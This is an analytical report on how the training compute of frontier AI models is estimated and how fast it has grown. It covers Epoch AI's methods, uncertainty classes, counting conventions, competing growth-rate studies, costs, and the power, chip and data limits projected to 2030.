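Across all the data, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to place a model on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but poor for deciding whether a model is above a legal limit. Two of the seven estimates in the table, for Qwen2.5 72B and the middle Llama model, were above 10^25 FLOP when the model's known compute was below it.

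The real errors could well be larger. Epoch AI could only test the method on models with known compute, but applies it to models from secretive developers, whose training may be more efficient. If so, imputation will overestimate their compute. Epoch AI declined to impute a value for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the other models, so its training might be more efficient and its compute overestimated. Epoch AI also advises leaving imputed values out of any study of how well compute predicts scores, because they would make the study circular.

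Epoch AI does not estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computation when they answer a question, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute, so the method would overestimate it. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is unavailable for most of the models whose developers disclose the least.

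### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI labels the records in its database by how uncertain they are. Its documentation gives 90% confidence intervals of a factor of 3 in either direction for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" records and 31 for "Speculative" records. A record gets the label of its most uncertain value among compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the label can overstate the uncertainty about compute.

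Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". These appear to correspond to the same three classes.

| Class | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-precision | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| High-precision | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
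| High-precision | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware, statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| Low-precision | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time |
| Low-precision | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Low-precision | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| Speculative | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
| Speculative | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Likely base model and the developer's resources |

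The classes are coarse. A factor of 3 is too wide for Llama 3.1 405B, where the simple and detailed counts differ by about 6%. For Grok-3, it seems rather narrow, because much of the evidence comes from the company's own statements. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from this.

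Errors can also pass from one estimate to another. Inflection AI disclosed that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much training compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. But the company had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model needed at least as much, which was enough to put it on the list.

The list labels its estimate for GPT-4 low-precision, but Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports. One report cited by Erben and colleagues gives the hardware as about 25,000 A100 chips. If that is correct, the rest of the estimate is fairly well constrained. Erben and colleagues give two to four months as the usual length of a leading training run. At 30% to 50% utilization, 25,000 A100s would perform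 between 1.2 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI's figure is near the middle of this range. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the report is true.

### Counting conventions

Two people with complete records of the same training run can still report different totals, partly because they may count operations differently. Some papers and profilers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, as chip makers usually do when they state peak speeds. Anyone who mixes the two conventions will be off by a factor of two.

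**Numerical precision.** OpenAI, Epoch AI and the European Commission count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, arguing that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues suggested that the 6 in the 6ND formula could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a network design with 1-bit weights, because its operations need about 1/38 of the energy of 16-bit ones. The total would then measure energy more than operations. Equal counting is much easier to check, but it treats a very crude operation the same as a precise one.

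To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission exclude these repeated operations because they don't improve the model. Counting a full repeat of the forward pass would raise the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Ignoring the attention term for Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeds that limit.

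**Fine-tuning.** Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. For reinforcement learning, estimators also need a multiplier other than six. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter and token for GRPO, which has the model generate a group of answers to each question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts ten for a method of this kind because it treats generating the answers as a separate pass. *Neural Thickets* counts fourteen for PPO, which also trains a second network to judge the answers. Using six for these methods would leave out from a quarter to more than half of the operations.

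Developers often start from a model that someone else has already trained. Epoch AI includes the compute from that original training in its estimates. If a company uses 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, the resulting model's training compute is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by this method, whereas counting only the fine-tuning would give 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute is harder to estimate when a developer combines several models. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer joining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest component, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. The European Commission includes the compute behind all the combined weights, which would make the total 10^26 FLOP. The Frontier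 Model Forum would also add up the components if the developer trains the combined model further.

Developers train and later abandon many versions of a model. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these failed runs out of the estimate because the final model does not directly contain anything learned in them, and Erben and colleagues agree. Epoch AI also leaves them out, partly because developers seldom report how much compute the runs used.

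## How datasets turn estimates into a growth rate

Researchers calculate a growth rate by plotting compute estimates for many models against their release dates and fitting a line. Studies since 2021 have reported rates from almost no growth to more than 9× a year, and the rates differ mostly because the studies cover different models. For the largest models, the best-supported rates are between 4× and 5× a year, and Epoch AI currently gives 5×.

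### Fitting the line

Researchers first decide which models to include. They then run a regression, which finds the straight line closest to a set of points, on the logarithm of each model's training compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

C is the compute in FLOP, t is the release date in years, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude a year. The closest line is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b a year and doubles every 3.6/b months. For instance, a slope of 0.7 means growth of 5× a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

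Most of these studies use a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the slope is. Researchers draw models at random from the dataset to make a new sample of the same size, in which some models appear several times and others not at all. They fit a line to this sample and repeat the process, typically a thousand times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 90% or 95% of the slopes. In their 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, because different estimation methods can disagree by about that much.

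Random errors in the estimates for single models mostly cancel out, and an error that doubles every estimate raises the trend line without changing its slope. Only an error that grows over time changes the growth rate, and it has to be large to change it much. If the estimates were accurate for 2010 but had drifted to twice the true value by 2024, a true growth rate of 4.1× a year would appear as 4.3×.

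The rule researchers use to choose models can have a much larger effect on the slope. The bootstrap does not measure this effect, only how much the slope would vary with another draw of similar models.

Notable models also scatter widely around their trend. In Epoch AI's current data, Google's language model BERT-Large, from October 2018, took 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP to train. A language model that the University of Hyderabad published a month later took 2.0 × 10^15, or 140,000 times less. Across all 428 models in the dataset, the release date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The slope is still fairly certain because the dataset has many models and spans 15 years, but the trend line predicts the compute of any particular model poorly.

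### Comparing only the record holders

Lyzhov's 2021 post on the stall after 2018 compared the largest models directly instead of fitting a line. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. That is growth of about 1.2× a year over the 31 months between them.

A comparison like this depends heavily on a few estimates. In the comments on the post, readers questioned Lyzhov's figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. He had multiplied 12 agents by 44 days and 32 TPU boards each, assumed 33% utilization, and got 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. An earlier forum calculation used 600 agents, 14 days, 16 TPUs each and 50% utilization to get 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which suggested that OpenAI's 2018 trend was roughly on track. Lyzhov replied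 that DeepMind had probably trained the 600 agents one after another within the 14 days, so the earlier calculation counted the same chips many times. Another comment corrected Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10^22 FLOP because he had confused TPU chips with boards.

These estimates for one model differ by a factor of 40, and the highest of them would have meant no stall at all. (Epoch AI's data now give 1.1 × 10^23, so Lyzhov was much closer than the earlier calculation.)

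The choice of starting point matters just as much. Without the AlphaGo programs, the largest model in Epoch AI's data up to mid-2018 is ResNeXt-101, an image classifier from May 2018 that took 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took 36 times as much two years later, so compute grew almost 6× a year. If the comparison starts instead from AlphaGo, an exceptional project, the same period can look like a stall.

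### Three eras and a cutoff chosen by eye

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" models from 1952 to 2022, several times as many as any earlier study of training compute. To be included, a model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example because it had more than 1,000 citations or was historically important. These criteria are hard to apply to new models, so the researchers used their own judgment for models from 2020 onward. They also left out a few models that used exceptionally little compute for their time, often in unusual fields such as poker.

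They divided the history into three eras:

- **Before 2010**, compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% interval: 17.0 to 29.3), roughly in line with Moore's law.
- **From 2010**, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) for most models.
- **From late 2015**, a separate group of "large-scale" models, beginning with AlphaGo, started two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1).

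The split into two groups could explain why earlier studies disagreed. OpenAI's 2018 trend line ran from ordinary models up to the first large-scale ones, so it was very steep. Lyzhov mainly compared large-scale models with each other, so he found little growth.

But the evidence for a separate group is weak. Sevilla and colleagues sorted the models by Z-score, which measures how far a model's compute (on a logarithmic scale) lies above or below the average for models from around the same time:

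Z = (log C − mean of log C) / standard deviation of log C

The researchers labeled models with a Z-score of at least 0.76 as large-scale. They say they first decided from the chart which models belonged in the group, then chose a cutoff that would select them. In a normal distribution, 22% of values have a Z-score above 0.76. In one of their fits, the large-scale group contains 19 of the 79 models since 2016, or 24%, so the cutoff selects about as many models as it would if there were only one group. The researchers wrote that they were "not confident" in the distinction between large-scale and other models.

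The exact cutoff makes little difference. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 enlarges the large-scale group from 20 models to 32, and the group's doubling time since 2016 rises from 10.3 months to 11.6. Starting the trend for all models in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time even less, from 5.6 months to 5.7.

The growth rate also varies by field. Compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for image models. For 13 game-playing systems, the central estimate is 4.5 months, but the interval runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means compute was shrinking, so these systems are too few and too varied to establish that compute grew at all.

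### The 2024 update

Sevilla and Roldán updated the analysis for Epoch AI in 2024, using 333 compute estimates instead of the 98 that the 2022 study had for the period since 2010. They found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. This roughly confirmed the 4.4× rate from the 2022 data. The models released since February 2022 also give a central estimate of 4.4×, but they could not have confirmed the rate alone, because two years of such scattered data leave an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

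For frontier models, which the update defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, the rate was 5.3× a year (4.9× to 5.7×). The 2022 study's Z-score rule would have given 3.7× (3.4× to 4.0×) on the same data. Over five years, the higher rate gives six times as much total growth. The number of top models included hardly matters, since the rate stays between 5.15× and 5.44× for every number from 5 to 20.

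However, a single straight line does not fit the frontier models very well. Sevilla and Roldán also tried a line with a bend and compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes extra parameters. The bent line scored better in every resampled dataset. When they excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the best place for the bend was the start of 2018, and compute then grew 4.2× a year (3.6× to 4.9×).

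Notable models as a whole showed no clear bend. The bent line scored better in only 42% of the resampled datasets, and the interval for its recent growth rate ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year. The upper end is probably so high because, in some samples, the bend fell so late that the second part of the line covered only a few months.

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year (7.4× to 12.2×) between June 2017, when Google published the Transformer, and May 2024. That period includes a few early years when language models were catching up from far below the largest models in other fields. For the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to 5.0× a year (3.1× to 7.3×) around mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out. If the fit also allows a sudden jump at that point, the later rate is 6.7×, so the 5× estimate is less certain than it may seem.

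Training compute for the largest models at individual companies grew at similar rates: 5.3× a year at OpenAI, 4.9× at Google DeepMind and 7.1× at Meta. Using only OpenAI's main GPT models gives an estimate of 10.9× a year, but there are just five of them, and the interval is 4.0× to 62.6×. A trend line through GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 is likely to overestimate the growth of the field.

### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

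Epoch AI checked whether 4× to 5× a year was a sensible summary by starting from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and calculating how large the leading models of 2023 should have been. The table also shows this calculation for 3.2× and 6.9× a year, the growth rates for notable and frontier models, respectively, in Epoch AI's data up to June 2020.

| Yearly growth | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
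| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2× (notable models to June 2020) | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4× | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5× | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9× (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The rates of 4× and 5× come close, but Epoch AI calculated them from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so they are not real forecasts. The rates for data up to June 2020 are a fairer test. A forecaster using them would have been off by a factor of about three for GPT-4 and up to about five for Gemini Ultra. Those errors are large, but far smaller than that of the 2018 trend, which overestimated GPT-4's compute more than 5,000-fold.

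Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a better test of the 2024 update because it came out after the update's data ended. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for that month, and 5× a year gives about 1 × 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies growth of about 4.2× a year since GPT-3.

### What to do about AlphaGo

Using a trend line whose slope can change, Epoch AI estimates growth after 2018 at 3.3× a year (2.8× to 4.1×) with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 4.2× without them. If the line can also jump where the slope changes, the estimates are 4.4× with them and 4.8× without. So even analysts who use the same dataset and roughly the same period could report rates from 3.3× to 4.8×.

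The two programs had a similar effect in the 2022 study, where Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to models that had set a new compute record. Excluding them shortened the doubling time for 2016 to 2022 from 8.5 to 7.5 months and made the line fit much better. It also increased the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because some later models had fallen short only of AlphaGo Zero's record.

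Epoch AI excluded these programs because, unlike typical modern models, they spend most of their compute on simulated games. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is a little less convincing now that developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which also generate much of their own training data. Removing outliers after seeing the chart also has the same weakness as choosing a cutoff by eye.

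The programs may not even have been outliers. Rahman and colleagues described them as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI's current data on notable models list AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. The AlphaGo Zero figure is about 300 times lower than the one in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and both current figures are below the one for an AlphaGo version from early 2016. If the current figures are right, GPT-3 took almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, rather than 1.5 times as much, and there was no stall for Lyzhov to find.

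Epoch AI doesn't explain the change in its notes on the chart. The new figures may leave out the simulated games. If so, the programs used as much compute as previously thought, and only the counting rule has changed.

### The studies side by side

The table converts all the results to yearly growth. The intervals are 95% for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% for Epoch AI.

| Study | Period | Selection | Models | Growth a year |
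| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2017 | Well-known, compute-heavy results | 15 | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 2017–2020 | Largest model at each end | 2 | about 1.2× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1952–2010 | Milestone models | 19 | 1.5× (1.3–1.6) |
| Same | 2010–2022 | Milestone models | 98 | 4.4× (3.8–5.3) |
| Same | 2010–2022 | Without large-scale models | 72 | 4.3× (2.5–6.9) |
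| Same | 2015–2022 | Large-scale models only | 16 | 2.3× (1.6–2.9) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–2024 | Notable models | 333 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| Same | 2010–2024 | Top 10 at release | – | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
| Same | 2018–2024 | Top 10, without two AlphaGo programs | – | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Same | 2018–2024 | Top 10, with them | – | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) |
| Same | 2017–2024 | Notable language models | – | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) |
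| Same | 2020–2024 | Top 10 language models | – | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |
| Epoch AI, current data | 2010–2025 | Notable models | 428 | 4.7× (4.3–5.2) |

The most extreme rates come from small samples, AlphaGo, or language models while they were catching up. The broad samples since 2010 all give between 4× and 5.5× a year. The starting date matters most at the frontier, where growth was 6.9× a year up to June 2020 but 5.3× over the whole period to May 2024. A regulator predicting when models will cross a threshold should therefore use a recent rate for the largest models, even though its interval is wider than the one for all notable models since 2010.

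### The database behind the trend

Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for the 2022 study. By November 2026, it covered more than 3,700 models, although many have no compute estimate. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI offers four versions for download: all models, notable models, frontier models, and "large-scale" models, now defined as those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. It recommends the notable models for data analysis.

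According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, a model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark;
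- comparable historical significance;
- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

These criteria have changed over time. The 2022 study had no cost criterion and required only 1,000 citations, a figure that Epoch AI still gives on the database's main page. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Models* page defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest at release, but by November the definition was one of the five largest. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the documentation has no entry for the new citation threshold or the move to the top five. The narrower definition of a frontier model should make little difference to the growth rate, since the 2024 update found almost the same growth for the top five as for the top ten.

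The cost criterion could matter more. Training cost rises with compute, so the criterion selects models partly by the quantity that the trend is supposed to measure. Few models from the early 2010s could have cost a million dollars to train, while many recent ones did. The criterion therefore adds high-compute models mostly at the recent end of the chart, which makes the line steeper. This may be part of the reason that Epoch AI's rate for notable models has risen from 4.1× in 2024 to 4.7× in the current data. (The headline above the same chart says 4.4×.)

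Uneven coverage could also make growth at the frontier look faster than it was. The database has 283 language and vision models from 2010 to 2018, and more than 2,300 since. With so few early models, a fairly ordinary one could rank among the ten largest of its time, which would lower the starting point of the frontier trend. This is less of a problem for trends that start in 2018 or 2020.

Recent academic models are also scarce. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University, counts 61 notable models for 2024. Companies developed 55 of them on their own, and universities developed none without an industry partner. The AI Index warns against taking the zero literally, since academic papers often need years to gain recognition. As these papers collect citations, Epoch AI may add more small models for recent years, which would lower the growth rate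 for notable models somewhat.

The AI Index takes its data on notable models from Epoch AI, using a snapshot of 900 models from March 17, 2025. Its statement that training compute doubles roughly every five months is also Epoch AI's estimate. Readers can easily mistake it for independent confirmation because the Index's highlights attribute the figure only to "new research". Most current statements about the growth of training compute depend on this one database, so an error in its selection rules would affect nearly all of them.

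### The current rate

As of November 2026, Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold in that time.

At 5× a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months. With the interval of 4× to 6× a year, the range is 15 to 20 months, so a regulator can predict fairly well when the largest runs will pass the next power of ten, provided that growth has not slowed since Grok 4 set the last known record in 2025. The uncertainty is much larger over five years, because growth of 6× a year leads to almost eight times as much compute as growth of 4×.

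## What drives the growth and what could end it

Frontier training compute has grown 4× to 5× a year because developers use more chips, run them for longer and replace them with faster ones. Most of this growth costs money, and people have been predicting its end since 2018. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling time OpenAI reported could not last, but growth continued at a slower but still very fast rate. In late 2026, the tightest limit appears to be the supply of memory for AI chips. The next limit is probably the length of training runs.

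### Chips, speed and time

A chip-time estimate is the product of the number of chips, their speed, the training time and the utilization, so the growth rates of these four factors also multiply. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three, using frontier models (those among the ten largest at release) since 2018.

| Factor | Growth a year (80% interval) | Share of the growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
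| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | about a third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | just over a quarter |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's direct measurement of compute growth is 4.2×. The two differ mainly because developers disclose different details for different models, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models for which it knew all three values, the product grew 4.3× a year, which was not significantly different from 4.2×. Utilization also rose by about 1.1× a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models. Including it would raise the product from 3.6× to 4.0×.

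The shares depend somewhat on which models Epoch AI includes. Among the five largest models at release, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year.

The same calculation works for a pair of models. Compared with AlexNet in 2012, Llama 3.1 405B used about 8,200 times as many chips, each about 630 times as fast, for about 14 times as long. Multiplying these factors gives 72 million, which is close to the 78 million-fold difference between the two models' compute estimates.

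### What the growth costs

Doubling the number of chips or the length of a training run roughly doubles the cost. A developer can do more computation for the same money only if computation gets cheaper, so the growth factor of compute is that of spending multiplied by that of compute per dollar.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 45 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Chips remain useful after a training run, so the estimates count only the value they lose during the run, assuming a loss of about 28% a year as better chips appear. The estimates also include networking and energy. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4× a year (95% interval: 2.0× to 3.1×). Using cloud rental prices instead, the typical run cost about twice as much, but the growth rate was similar, at 2.6×.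 Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess, raised the growth rate to 2.9×.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although buying the chips would have cost about $800 million. The larger number is a better guide to who can start such a project. Individual estimates could be off by a factor of up to three or four for most models, and up to five for those trained on Google's chips.

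Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5× a year. If a training run cost $40 million in 2023, a run in 2027 would cost $1.3 billion with growth of 2.4× a year, or $6 billion with growth of 3.5×.

Compute per dollar has improved more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then grew at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use theoretical peak speeds and count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, so developers who switch to less precise arithmetic gain more than 49%.

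Multiplying the 3.5× annual growth in spending by the 1.49× annual improvement in chip prices gives 5.2×, close to the 5× growth in training compute. The match is partly luck, because the estimates cover different periods. For the earlier years, Cottier and colleagues estimated 2.4× growth in spending and assumed a 1.38× improvement in chip prices, which multiply to only 3.3×. Their price trend is for 32-bit arithmetic, so the shift to 16-bit training probably explains much of the shortfall. On the current figures, about three-quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from higher spending, so sustaining this pace depends on spending continuing to rise.

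### Early predictions of an end

In July 2018, Carey worked out how long anyone could afford OpenAI's trend. Compute for the largest projects was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computation took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest project therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments, and considered two ceilings:

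- **A large company.** Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. The largest project would cost that much in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- **The US government.** At 1% of GDP, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost, the government could spend $200 billion. The trend would get there in 5 to 6 years.

Specialized chips that made computation 1,000 times cheaper would extend the trend by only 3 to 4 years, so Carey estimated that it could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. The starting cost has little effect on these limits. Cottier and colleagues later estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $600,000, and starting from that figure would have extended Carey's limits by only about a year and a half.

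Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware. Carey was right to doubt this, but developers did not run out of money. GPT-4 came out shortly after the end of the range he gave for companies, and it cost 1/500 of his $20 billion ceiling. Carey had presented his figures as upper bounds, and the trend broke long before it reached them.

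In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers from five areas of AI to estimate how much compute better results require. In image recognition, they found that compute rose with the ninth power of performance (95% interval: 7 to 13.9), so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much compute.

In theory, halving a network's error could take as little as 16 times the compute. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. If the network has to grow in step with the data, it also needs four times as many parameters, and compute depends on the product of the two.

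Thompson and colleagues then extrapolated from the measured relationship that cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 11.5% to 5% would take about 10^28 FLOP and cost $100 billion. They considered such costs prohibitive and concluded that progress along current lines was becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

Training compute has kept growing. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, the largest language model at the time of the extrapolation. The extrapolation assumed 2020 hardware, at roughly $1 million per 10^23 FLOP, which would make GPT-4 five times as expensive as Cottier and colleagues estimate. The result also depended heavily on the choice of curve. An exponential curve fit the data about as well but put the cost of the same ImageNet target at $10^19, 100 million times the original $100 billion, so the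 data cannot show when progress will become unaffordable. Even $100 billion no longer looks impossible, since Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year.

### The 2022 forecast and its advice to policymakers

By January 2022, the 3.4-month trend implied absurd costs. In *AI and Compute*, written for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser priced the trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. At those rates, the largest model at the end of 2021 should have cost over $450 million to train. A single training run would cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than the US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027.

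Chips would have run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. At the trend's rate of growth, by December 2025 training one model would have required every AI chip in every data center for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would change that date by only a year.

They expected the trend to break within two to three years and thought it might have done so already. It had, since training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days and the trend line predicted 20,000. More than a year before GPT-4's release, they calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming it had 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. That is less than twice Epoch AI's current estimate.

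Lohn and Musser's broader conclusion was less accurate. They thought progress would soon depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, but compute kept growing fast after the 3.4-month doubling trend ended. They also saw the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips as arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example was a model trained on 4,480 GPUs, and Meta later used more than three times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B.

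They gave policymakers three pieces of advice:

1. Put talent ahead of outspending rivals on compute, by investing in AI education and giving more H-1B work visas to AI researchers.
2. Use the planned National AI Research Resource, a US program to support researchers, to teach technical skills as well as to provide compute.
3. Encourage the owners of large models to give vetted outside researchers access, while keeping potentially dangerous models secure.

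The first two may still be good ideas, but the argument for them relied partly on a slowdown that has not happened. The third has held up better, because it depends on only a few organizations being able to afford the largest models, and rising costs have made that more true. The forecast also gave CSET a reason to doubt compute as a policy tool. A later CSET event announcement still described the growth in compute as slowing, and argued that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were".

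### Power, chips, data and latency

Carey showed that one rate of growth could not last, as did Lohn and Musser. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether a slower rate, 4× a year, could continue through 2030. At that rate, the largest training run would grow from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 to 2 × 10^29 in 2030. Epoch AI then estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

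| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

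Training Llama 3.1 405B took 27 megawatts of power, or 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Aluminum smelters, which are among the most energy-intensive facilities, need up to about 1 gigawatt.

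**Chips.** The same run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to produce around 100 million of them.

**Data.** The web has about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times as many as the largest known training dataset in 2024. A model that makes good use of 30 times as much data also needs about 30 times as many parameters, so text alone would allow 900 times as much compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video could raise this limit, but it is unclear how much they would improve a model's reasoning, which is one reason the range for data is the widest.

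**Latency.** Some training steps must happen in order. A model must finish one batch of data and adjust its weights before it starts the next, and within a batch each layer must be computed after the previous one. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The resulting limit on the size of training runs should not matter before 2030.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power likely to run short first and chips second. It left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars the cluster would cost. Growth has kept up with the projection so far. Grok 4 took more than twice the compute projected for July 2025.

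### How long a run can usefully last

The power estimate assumes that training runs will become three times as long, or about seven months. They cannot usefully get much longer than that. A developer who wants to release a model on a certain date can train it for longer by starting earlier, but only with the older chips and methods available then. Past a certain point, the extra training time no longer makes up for the outdated technology.

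The best length follows from how fast the technology improves. Epoch AI assumes that compute per dollar grows 1.35× a year and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. For a fixed release date, a run of L years then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

L × (1.35 × 3)^(−L)

This is largest when

L = 1 / ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 0.71 years

or 8.6 months. With the newer figure of 1.49× for compute per dollar, the result is 8.0 months. Epoch AI's interval is much wider, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the speed of algorithmic progress is so uncertain.

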